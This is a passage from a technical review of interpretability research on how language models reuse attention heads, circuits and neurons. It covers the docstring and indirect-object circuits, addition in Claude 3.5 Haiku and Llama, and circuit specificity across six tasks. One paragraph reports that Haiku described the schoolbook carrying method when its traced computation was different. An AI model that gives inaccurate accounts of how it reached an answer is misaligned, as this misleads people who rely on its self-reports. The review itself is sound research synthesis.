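The last token alone doesn't determine which role the head takes. When X was a comma and the researchers replaced C with `=`, the head appeared to switch to induction. They suggest this helps with default values, as in `size=None, files="/home"`.

Experiments on narrow prompts can also miss entire heads. Heads 0.2 and 0.4 seem to be essential to the circuit, but neither stood out in the three experiments, because patching detects only information that differs between the two prompts. Head 0.4 helps head 1.4 distinguish the latest docstring line from earlier ones, and those lines were in the same order in every prompt. The researchers found head 0.4's role by swapping its attention patterns at A and B, which reversed head 1.4's preference between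 the two names.

The final circuit had eight heads and was right 42% of the time when run alone. The full model was right 56% of the time, and removing two heads outside the circuit raised this to 72%. Those two heads presumably help on other text.

### The same head on ordinary text

In a 2023 follow-up, members of the docstring project studied head 1.4 on 5,000 samples of its training data. They examined about 5 million attention patterns, each showing where the head attended from one position, and classified a pattern only if simple behaviours explained at least 95% of it. Attending to previous tokens was the most common behaviour, followed by inactivity. Many patterns fitted no category. On new lines with three or seven spaces of indentation, about 87% went unclassified, apparently because the head often attended from these lines to an earlier, more deeply indented one.

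The team then wrote prompts for three of the behaviours and, at the relevant position, forced the head to attend only to the opening marker.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct top prediction, before and after | Probability of the correct token, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93%, 25% | 0.28, 0.09 |
| Deeper indentation | 50 | 100%, 4% | 0.55, 0.11 |
| Previous token | 50 | 100%, 80% | 0.87, 0.40 |

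Doing the same at other positions had little effect, so the model was using the head for that job. Because the team chose prompts on which the head showed each behaviour, the results don't measure how much each behaviour matters in ordinary text.

The team believes that using one head for several purposes saves parameters, which is the compression explanation. They couldn't work out how the head switches between roles, so a common rule behind some of them remains possible. (The reverse also happens, with several heads sharing one attention behaviour.)

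Heads that mix several operations seem to be normal in larger models. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) classifies the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, excluding attention on uninformative tokens. For the median head, the most common operation accounts for less than a quarter of the remaining attention. That figure depends on how finely one divides attention into operations, and all the text came from four novels, so the result doesn't cover code.

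### Narrow prompts or a toy model

In a forum discussion, a researcher who worked on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* made a broader objection to narrow prompt sets. The researcher had once studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. This quickly revealed patterns and led to a partial explanation, but the explanation failed on the full range of text, where the components were doing other things, often as their main function. The researcher worried less about incomplete explanations than about ones that mislead as soon as the text changes.

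A researcher from Redwood Research, where Wang and colleagues had worked, asked whether this meant that studying a real model on narrow prompts was no better than training a toy model on the same prompts and studying that. The researcher mostly thought so and was inclined to make toy models the default. After skimming at least 10,000 passages of web text, the researcher thought GPT-2 would gain little from doing the exact indirect object task well. But narrow prompts would still be useful for finding out why a model behaves strangely in one particular situation.

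The framework researcher replied that the toy model might even be preferable. A real model probably has many circuits in superposition with the one under study. Narrow prompts leave most of them inactive, but a broader range of text can activate them and make the explanation fail. A toy model's training data contains only the behaviour under study, so an explanation is more likely to be true of that model. But a toy model avoids superposition, and what it has learned may not resemble what the large model does.

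In the indirect object circuit, the label "negative name mover" fits only narrow prompts. It describes what certain heads did on one set of sentences in one model. On those prompts, from Wang and colleagues, the heads seem to work against the right answer. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) describes such heads as copy suppression heads, which lower the score of a word that has already appeared and that the model is about to predict strongly. In the Pythia models, heads of this kind help with the indirect object task by lowering the score of the wrong name. Tigges and colleagues add that nobody had yet characterised name movers on the full range of text.

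Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, tried the toy-model approach. The training data had six names, two sentence patterns and only 60 possible sequences. With one layer and one head, the model divided its probability about equally between the two names. With two heads in that layer, it was always right. If $c$ and $w$ are the directions for the correct and wrong names, one head writes roughly $c + w$ and the other roughly $c - w$. Their sum is $2c$, so the wrong name cancels out. (The second head's output is less tidy than this, since it also contains some of the correct name's direction and of the sum.)

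Adhikari argues that circuits in large models may be needlessly complex because those models learn many tasks at once. Comparing the toy model with GPT-2 small doesn't isolate that cause, because GPT-2 small also had to handle 15 templates and a full vocabulary, and to predict whether a name should come next. The toy model's two-head circuit doesn't appear in GPT-2 small, so explaining it completely would still leave GPT-2's own method unexplained, which is the drawback the framework researcher conceded.

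### Names and coloured objects

A component used in several tasks may perform the same step in each. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested this in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, using GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the model that Wang and colleagues studied. They first found the indirect object circuit again in this model. Then they searched for the circuit behind a different task, in which the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to name the colour of the pencil. In both tasks, the model has to choose one of several words from the prompt and copy it.

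Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. The heads that detect repetition responded to the second "pencil" as they did to the second "John", and mostly the same mover heads copied the answer. The circuits differed in how they selected what to copy. For names, three inhibition heads steered the movers away from the repeated name, and a negative mover lowered its score. For colours, three "content gatherer" heads instead directed the movers to the object the question was about.

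GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour prompts correctly, though it always named one of the three colours listed. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Intervening on the inhibition heads alone raised it to 81.5%.

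The higher accuracy is not strong evidence by itself, because the researchers had to know the answer to decide which colours were wrong. A head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to will help if someone directs it to the wrong answers. The change in the mover heads further along is more informative, because they attended less to the wrong colours after the intervention on the inhibition heads, as expected from the indirect object circuit. This suggests that inhibition and copying form a general unit that works on both names and colours.

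Merullo and colleagues interpret the overlap as reuse of an algorithm, and their evidence fits that explanation better than compression. They predicted that the two tasks would share a process, and the shared heads did the same job in both. They also note that the circuit for judging whether one year comes after another shares almost no heads with the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, so overlap isn't automatic. However, they chose two similar tasks, and heads shared between similar tasks can still do unrelated work elsewhere. In a later comparison of six tasks, ablating one task's components also impaired performance on unrelated tasks, which is harder to explain by a shared algorithm.

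### The circuit on other prompts

Removing repeated names should fail if both names repeat, as they do when "Mary was happy" comes between the opening clause and "John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues tried similar sentences, and GPT-2 small chose the wrong name 23% of the time, so it was still usually right. When the added sentence repeated the subject instead, the error rate was only 0.4%.

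Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the isolated circuit on such sentences. It did better than the whole model:

| Times the right name appears | Full model's logit difference | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
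| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The test itself caused this, because it cuts every connection outside the circuit, and only the subject repeated in the original prompts. The heads that detect repetition therefore kept their input from the second "John" but lost it from the second "Mary". They could no longer detect that "Mary" repeated, so the circuit always ruled out "John", the wrong answer, a flaw that did not show up on the original prompts.

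Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits on the new sentences. They found the same 26 heads, with 10 extra connections when the right name appeared twice and 20 when it appeared three times. However, the simple account of the heads' algorithm did not hold for these sentences. In the full model, repetition signals for both names compete. One previous token head favours whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is the right one.

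Larger changes to the prompts give less reassuring results. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compares seven pairs of variants of the task in GPT-2 small, such as sentences with two people or three, active or passive sentences, and names or single letters. For each pair, Rai, Geva and Yao found a circuit on each variant and tried it on the other. The circuits transferred in only one direction for six pairs, which could mean that one circuit contains the other, and in neither direction for the seventh.

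These results can both be right if the same heads pass different information to one another, which a list of shared heads would not show. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) report something close to this in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They traced a circuit for each prompt separately and found that the circuits clustered by prompt structure, with heads receiving systematically different signals in different clusters. Across languages, the model reused its components, but the signals between them were often specific to one language.

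Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, go further and argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. They too found that circuits depend on the template, in two models and on three tasks, including indirect objects. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups whose circuits had almost no connections in common. In one example, patching in a circuit that favoured plural verbs in one sentence made the model favour singular verbs in another.

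Other work on agreement is more encouraging. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports a circuit whose activations can control the verb even when they come from a different template. The circuit was 81–88% sufficient on most altered versions of the main template, compared with 83% on the original. It failed when an extra adverb came just before the verb, and activations from the simplest template didn't transfer to the others. Makou and colleagues also found that agreement circuits transferred well, but their tests changed the words rather than the sentence structure. The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Circuits that share few connections may still be interchangeable ways of doing the same computation.

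### Choosing the dataset

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, November 2026) applied the same concern to new claims that individual neurons are easier to understand than researchers had thought. A major reason to interpret models is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and an explanation that works only on familiar text doesn't help much with that, however well it scores. The essay proposes testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt would.

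The essay lists kinds of text that would make the test harder: new patterns the model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens that trigger strange behaviour, documents emphasised in training, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. It has no experiments, so it doesn't show how much harder they would make the test. Some of these checks are easy to run. For example, Wang and colleagues tried their duplicate token heads on random tokens, and the heads still attended to earlier copies of the current token.

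Averaging over a broader dataset can merge separate mechanisms into a circuit that looks like one general mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao mixed arithmetic prompts with prompts about which object was in which box, and searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a single circuit. On a scale where 1 matches the full model, that circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. However, the circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic. Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 28% were in both of the separate circuits and 70% were in only one, so the search had largely merged two mechanisms.

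Their remedy is to group prompts by which connections matter for each one, then search for a circuit in each group. The grouping separated different tasks cleanly. It also separated variants of a single task in the seven cases, across three models, where neither variant's circuit worked on the other. When at least one variant's circuit did work on the other, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

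## Addition: several partial methods behind one answer

Grouping prompts by mechanism can't separate mechanisms that work together on the same prompt. Addition is a good task for studying such mechanisms because each sum has one right answer and researchers can test a model on every pair of two-digit numbers.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "calc: 36+59=". A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), describes the method and most of the experiments on this sum.

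### From a prompt to an attribution graph

The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses a few active features from a large dictionary, but it predicts an MLP block's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active on an average token, and a normalised error of about 22%.

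For a given prompt, the researchers substitute the transcoder for the MLP blocks and add "error nodes", which supply whatever it fails to reproduce. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation at their values from the original run. The direct effect of one feature on another is then linear:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of its connection to the later one on this prompt. The total input to a feature is the sum of the effects that reach it. An attribution graph draws features as nodes and these effects as arrows. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

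### Two paths to 95

To see what each addition feature responds to, the researchers recorded its activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In the graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers of roughly the right size feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. Another path works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a "_6 + _9" feature, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (The companion paper also separates out a path of intermediate precision.)

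The "_6 + _9" feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such an intermediate step. A feature that takes the two numbers directly as input adds a contribution from each and fires if the total passes a threshold. If it fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because those two sums together supply the same contributions. Neither of them equals 5, so the feature can't detect "the sum is 5" in general.

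Because the graph describes a substitute model, the researchers tested it by intervening in Haiku itself. They reversed the sign of a group of features and measured the effect on later features and on the answer. Reversing the "ends in 6" features suppressed the whole last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should give 92, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. Reversing the size features suppressed the estimate but not the last digit.

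Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It described the method taught in schools, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but this doesn't match the graph.

### The same feature in a citation

The "_6 + _9" feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one table of astronomical measurements, an observation starts at minute 6 and the previous ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number should be 45. In a list of academic references, it is active where the model predicts the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995.

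Lindsey and colleagues found that the graph for this citation shares five features with the simple addition graphs and also contains features for the journal's founding date. When they replaced the "_6 + _9" feature with "_9 + _9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

This is good evidence for reuse. If compression had packed an arithmetic feature together with an unrelated citation feature, we would not expect the swap to change the year exactly as addition predicts.

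The model can also use the output of the shared step for different purposes. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, but they also feed later features that use 9 to compute 27. Removing them would therefore impair both the model's ability to state a sum and its ability to use that sum in a longer calculation.

However, these examples are hand-picked. They also show reuse of a feature rather than a neuron, so the neurons could still be compressed.

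Labels based on ordinary text can also mislead. The researchers first thought a "_6 + _9" feature detected sums ending in 5, because a 5 tended to follow it. They corrected the mistake using the complete set of sums. Narrow prompts had given the misleading label for attention head 1.4 in the docstring model, but they helped here because they covered every case in the domain.

### What attribution graphs leave out

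Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. A major gap is that the graphs hold attention fixed, so they can show that information moved from one token to another but not why the model attended there. In the citation example, it remains unclear how the model recognises that it should add and which numbers to use.

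Other gaps come from the transcoder. Error nodes have no explanation, and when the model refused an obfuscated request for malware, they almost completely hid the source of the refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even when a feature's suppression is what matters.

Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. The number of separate paths in a graph therefore depends partly on how finely the transcoder divides the computation. Lindsey and colleagues regard the reuse they find as a lower bound because two features may belong to one mechanism.

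Even a transcoder that reproduced the activations perfectly might compute them differently from the original model. When the researchers made the same changes in the substitute and the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but grew less similar over further layers. The interventions are also a coarse check, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layers where the effect was largest.

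### A bag of heuristics

Haiku's paths resemble an earlier result about individual neurons. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied two sizes of Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last token, where MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards produce the answer.

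The researchers patched these neurons individually and kept the 200 with the largest effect in each layer, about 1.5% of the total. The model still did most of its arithmetic correctly when they set the other neurons in those layers to their averages. About 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to that operation.

Each important neuron seemed to follow a rule of thumb, or heuristic. For example, one neuron fires on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. It helps the model compute 226 − 68 = 158, but can't determine the answer alone.

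| Type of heuristic | When the neuron fires |
|---|---|
| Range | A number in the problem, or the answer, lies in a certain interval |
| Modulo | One of these leaves a certain remainder, such as an even number divided by 2 |
| Pattern | Its digits fit a template, such as a 1 in the hundreds and a 2 in the units |
| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal |
| Multi-result | The answer to a division is one of two to four particular numbers |

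An automatic test assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. The test was fairly lenient, requiring only a 60% match between the problems that activated a neuron most and those that fit the heuristic, and the researchers had defined the types by looking at neurons. The ablations are stronger evidence. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. Some neurons did not fire on problems that fit their heuristic, which would reduce the effect of removing them.

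Nikankin and colleagues then removed neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. They conclude that the models neither memorise every answer nor follow a single coherent algorithm.

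### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more unified method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They find that the models represent a number $a$ by its size and by its position on four dials:

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right], \qquad T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* proposes that models represent a number as a point on a generalised helix, described by nine values. One value grows linearly with the number, and the other eight are a cosine and a sine for each of four periods, $T$ = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair gives the number's position on a dial with $T$ marks. To add two numbers, the models would rotate one number's position on each dial by the other's angle, a procedure known as the Clock algorithm. To add 36 and 59 on the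 ten-mark dial, they would start at 6 and move nine marks to reach 5, the last digit of the sum. The 100-mark dial gives the full answer, 95, but its marks are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94. The marks on the ten-mark dial are 36° apart, which makes the last digit easier to read.

The researchers gave GPT-J a different first number and then restored only the original number's helix values. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for restoring the whole residual stream at that token. Using a polynomial with the same number of terms instead of the helix raised it by 3.1. Attention heads mostly in layers 9–14 carry the two numbers to the last token, MLP blocks 14–18 build the helix for the sum, and blocks 19–27 turn it into an answer.

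This account is still missing its central step. GPT-J could perform the rotation using the identity $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$, but Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find where it does this calculation. They also say the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods used together. The helix for the sum had less influence on the answer in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models.

### Whether the accounts conflict

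Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of models can't explain their different conclusions. Much of the difference comes from describing the computation at different levels. Kantamneni and Tegmark mainly describe the representation that neurons take as input, while Nikankin and colleagues describe when each neuron fires and which answers it promotes.

A single neuron that responds to a dial can look like a heuristic. Suppose a neuron's input is the cosine of the angle between the sum and 95 on one dial, and the neuron fires only when that cosine is above 0.9. On the ten-mark dial, it fires for every sum ending in 5, which is a pattern heuristic. On the 100-mark dial, it fires for sums from 88 to 102 (and again from 188), which is roughly a range heuristic. Ameisen and colleagues similarly regard Haiku's paths as high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method. The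 lookup features may supply a step like the one Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find, though nobody has shown this in the same model.

The accounts disagree about how unified the computation is. If the Clock account is complete, the heuristics are different readings of one shared representation of the sum, but if the heuristics account is right, many rules contribute independently, and some don't use periodic representations at all. For example, Haiku has features for sums that start with 9 or 95, which Ameisen and colleagues say Fourier terms can't describe. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still calls a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic an open problem.

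### Why removing a method may change little

Partial methods can overlap enough that a model still gets the right answer without one of them. Suppose a model scores every number from 0 to 198, and four detectors each add 5 to the scores of certain numbers. For 36 + 59, one detector does this for numbers from 90 to 99, one for numbers ending in 5, one for odd numbers and one for multiples of 5. Five extra points make a number about 148 times as likely.

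| Detectors removed | Probability of 95 |
|---|---|
| None | 89% |
| Odd numbers | 88% |
| Ending in 5 | 86% |
| Odd numbers and ending in 5 | 43% |
| 90 to 99 | 5% |

Removing the "ending in 5" detector hardly matters, because an odd multiple of 5 must end in 5. Removing the "odd numbers" detector matters even less. But with both gone, the model can't choose between 90 and 95.

A researcher who ablated one detector at a time would dismiss both of these and might call the range detector the addition circuit, although it can't distinguish 95 from 92. These detectors are already active before the ablation, unlike the backup heads in GPT-2 small, so no new activity appears afterward to reveal the redundancy.

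Necessity is therefore too strict a test of whether a component takes part, a point Ameisen and colleagues make about mechanisms that cooperate in parallel. Removing several components together helps, as the heuristic ablations showed. So does replacing a component's value and checking how the answer changes, as in the swap that turned 1995 into 1998. Reversing features, as in the experiments on 36 + 59, can also reveal a path's role, but it pushes the model away from its original answer, so it doesn't measure how well the model would do without the path.

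### Longer sums and other formats

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B on sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it has to estimate each carry before it has written the digits further right. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds column adds up to 5. The tens and units columns add up to 14 and 11, which contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 hundreds. Rounding this down gives a carry of 1, so the hundreds digit is 6.

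Wen and colleagues found that activations in the last layer vary smoothly with this unrounded value. They propose that the model estimates the value with some noise and then rounds it, so a true value of 0.98 can easily produce a carry of 1 instead of 0. This would explain why many errors are off by one. The proposed method, like Haiku's two paths, combines an exact local result with an approximate quantity. But the evidence comes mostly from probes and maps of the activations, not from interventions. Checking the decoded column sum against the decoded carry value did correct some wrong answers, so the activations held useful information even when the model failed.

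Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether three Llama 3 models use the same neurons for equations, word problems and Python code. Accuracy could vary widely by format; the smallest model solved 73% of multiplications written as code but only 21% written as equations. They ranked neurons separately for each format and kept those that ranked highly in all three. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing these shared neurons badly damaged arithmetic in every format, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later MLP blocks, while leaving the attention heads and earlier layers intact, preserved most of the performance on addition and subtraction.

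Naganna and colleagues then took problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Using about 50 top-ranked neurons per layer in each format, this corrected over 97% of failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit. However, these late neurons help write the answer, so copying their activations may just copy the answer. The result shows that the formats share a way of expressing the answer, but it is weaker evidence about why the model failed.

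The neurons' roles were also only partly consistent. For addition, 54% of the shared neurons had exactly the same set of heuristic types in all three formats, and for multiplication only 20% did. Some of this variation may come from the 60% matching threshold. The study tested the neurons only on arithmetic, so it can't show whether they also serve unrelated tasks.

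## Six tasks compared in five language models

Researchers can check whether one task's circuit also serves unrelated tasks by removing it and testing the model on those tasks. Li and Subramani do this for six tasks in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They ask whether a circuit is consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts matter on every example of a task, and whether it is specific to that task.

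### The tasks and the search methods

Two of the tasks are algorithmic: adding two-digit numbers, and evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)". Two others, indirect object identification and CopyColors, require the model to find something in the prompt. CopyColors is a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object in a short passage. The last two are the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science exam questions. The models were Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned versions of both, and Qwen3-4B. They were nearly perfect on indirect object identification and CopyColors but got only 57% to 88% of the logical expressions right, compared with about half for guessing.

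Li and Subramani divided each model into units of two sizes. The larger units, which they call components, are attention heads and whole MLP blocks. Each model has between 234 and 1,188 components. The smaller units are the neurons in the MLP blocks, so neuron-level circuits contain no attention heads. Each model has between 229,376 and 350,208 of these neurons.

The study used two methods to estimate the effect of patching each unit, because patching every unit separately on thousands of prompts would take too long. Both methods compare a prompt with a corrupted version that has a different answer, such as the same multiple-choice question with its options reordered. They multiply the difference in a unit's activation between the two prompts by a measure of how sensitive the answer is to that unit.

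Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) measures sensitivity by averaging the gradient over five points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one, because a single gradient can be close to zero even when a large change in the activation would matter. Relevance patching (RelP) uses a modified gradient that treats attention patterns and the normalisation scale as constants. It passes importance back through the layers without changing the total.

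Li and Subramani used 1,000 examples per task and, for each example, kept the 10% of units with the highest scores. A task's circuit consists of the units they kept on at least half of its examples. They then set the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

### Reuse, overlap and the specificity gap

Let $C_i$ be the units kept on example $i$, and $S^A$ the circuit for task $A$. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the number of percentage points of accuracy that task $A$ loses when the researchers remove task $B$'s circuit. The three measures are

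$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S^A \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}, \qquad J = \frac{|S^A \cap S^B|}{|S^A \cup S^B|}, \qquad \text{Gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

Reuse is the average share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit. $J$, the Jaccard overlap, is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no units. The specificity gap compares the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the average damage from removing the other five tasks' circuits.

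Suppose a task has three examples, whose units are {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e} and {a, b, f, g}. Only a, b and c appear in at least half of the examples, so they form the circuit. They make up 3/4, 3/4 and 1/2 of the three sets, so the average reuse is 67%. If another task's circuit is {a, b, h}, the two circuits share 2 of 4 distinct units, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.5. If removing the task's own circuit lowers its score by 50 points, and removing each of the other five tasks' circuits lowers it by 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 points, an average of 20, the gap is 50 − 20 = 30 points.

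Li and Subramani also measured necessity. They took the accuracy lost by removing the circuit, subtracted the accuracy lost by removing a random set of units of the same size and type, and divided the result by the original accuracy.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
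| Specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Same gap with averages instead of zeros | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Component-level circuits are consistent across examples but hardly specific. Neuron-level circuits are much more specific, but few neurons recur from one example to the next. When units must appear on 85% of examples instead of half, mean reuse for components falls to 60.8% under EAP-IG, and almost no neurons remain.

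### How much each circuit removes

The near-zero gap for components is less surprising given what the EAP-IG circuits contain. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% of components is 24 units, almost all of them MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 such blocks. Two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22. In the Gemma models, the circuits for logical expressions and indirect objects could even be identical. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks, and without them the model would probably fail at any task.

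MLP blocks may score highly partly because they are large. Each one in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons, and its score combines the effects of all of them. The size of the circuits also complicates the necessity test. If a circuit includes nearly all the MLP blocks, a random set from the rest of the model can't contain a similar number, so the test partly compares removing MLP blocks with removing attention heads.

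RelP selects fewer MLP blocks, and its component circuits had gaps of about 13 points in the two Gemma models but close to zero in the other three. Their necessity was low because removing random components did almost as much harm as removing the circuits. When any large removal breaks the model, the gap is weak evidence of which components a task needs.

Neuron-level circuits are much smaller, averaging 2,242 neurons in Gemma 2 2B, less than 1% of the total. When Li and Subramani built larger circuits from the top 30% of neurons, the specificity gap fell to 18.1 points under EAP-IG and 14.8 under RelP. Part of the contrast between components and neurons may therefore come from how much of the model each ablation removes. A fairer comparison would choose circuits of both kinds whose ablation does equal damage to their own task, then compare the damage to other tasks.

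### Neurons that recur across examples

Neuron-level circuits for different tasks barely overlap, except for the two ARC tasks. The addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B has about 850 neurons and shares, on average, only 25 with another task's circuit. But a neuron-level circuit covers only about 4% of the neurons selected on a typical example, and the overlap figures leave out the rest. Two tasks could share many neurons that matter on particular examples without sharing any that recur across examples.

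The neurons that do recur may partly reflect the wording of the prompts. Removing the neuron-level circuit for indirect objects left accuracy on that task unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template and that the features that select the name vary between examples. If this holds for other tasks, a neuron-level circuit may be partly specific to a prompt format.

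Features otherwise behaved much like neurons. Their average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model, and most of the difference came from addition. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Li and Subramani chose neurons as their main small unit partly because other researchers had traced neuron-level circuits that were about as sparse as feature-level ones. In this comparison, the feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, with 226 features on average, but they were no more specific.

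This is mildly surprising under the compression explanation, which predicts that specificity will improve when researchers replace neurons with the directions of the features themselves. However, the autoencoders left 6% to 53% of the variation in the activations unexplained, depending on the layer. Li and Subramani held this remainder fixed during the ablations, so they couldn't remove any part of a task's computation that it contained.

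### The parts that tasks share

Li and Subramani tested whether a component-level circuit has a part specific to its task by splitting each pair of circuits into the components in both and the components in only one. For this test they used only components that appeared on every example of a task. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components exclusive to one task mostly damaged other tasks at least as much as that task. Li and Subramani suggest that these exclusive components are either noise from the search or relevant to the task but unable to support it alone.

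When the part exclusive to addition was removed, accuracy fell by 95% on addition but by only 25% on the other tasks. Components can therefore be fairly specific, at least for a task with unusual demands. In the Gemma models, the top 1% of components for addition were mostly in the last few layers, whereas those for other tasks were in earlier layers. This fits the earlier finding that MLP neurons in the later layers of Llama 3 produce the answers to arithmetic problems.

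In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 of the 700 components appear in all six EAP-IG circuits. Fourteen are MLP blocks, half of all those in the model, and three are attention heads. Li and Subramani recorded where the heads attended from the end of 16 prompts per task:

- Head 4.10 sent 76% of its attention to the marker that opens the text.
- Head 9.21 divided its attention mainly between that marker and the body of the prompt, and it often attended to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.
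- Head 15.18 sent 74% to the body of the prompt. In addition problems 34% of its attention went to the digits, and in indirect object sentences 47% went to the names.

Head 15.18 might perform one general step, fetching whichever tokens the task requires, but its attention pattern can't establish this because it doesn't show what information the head passes on or how later components use it. Merullo and colleagues had better evidence of reuse between two similar tasks, because they also tested what the shared heads did. Nobody has yet run a similar test on the 14 MLP blocks, which make up most of the shared part of the circuits.

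### Two methods and two answers

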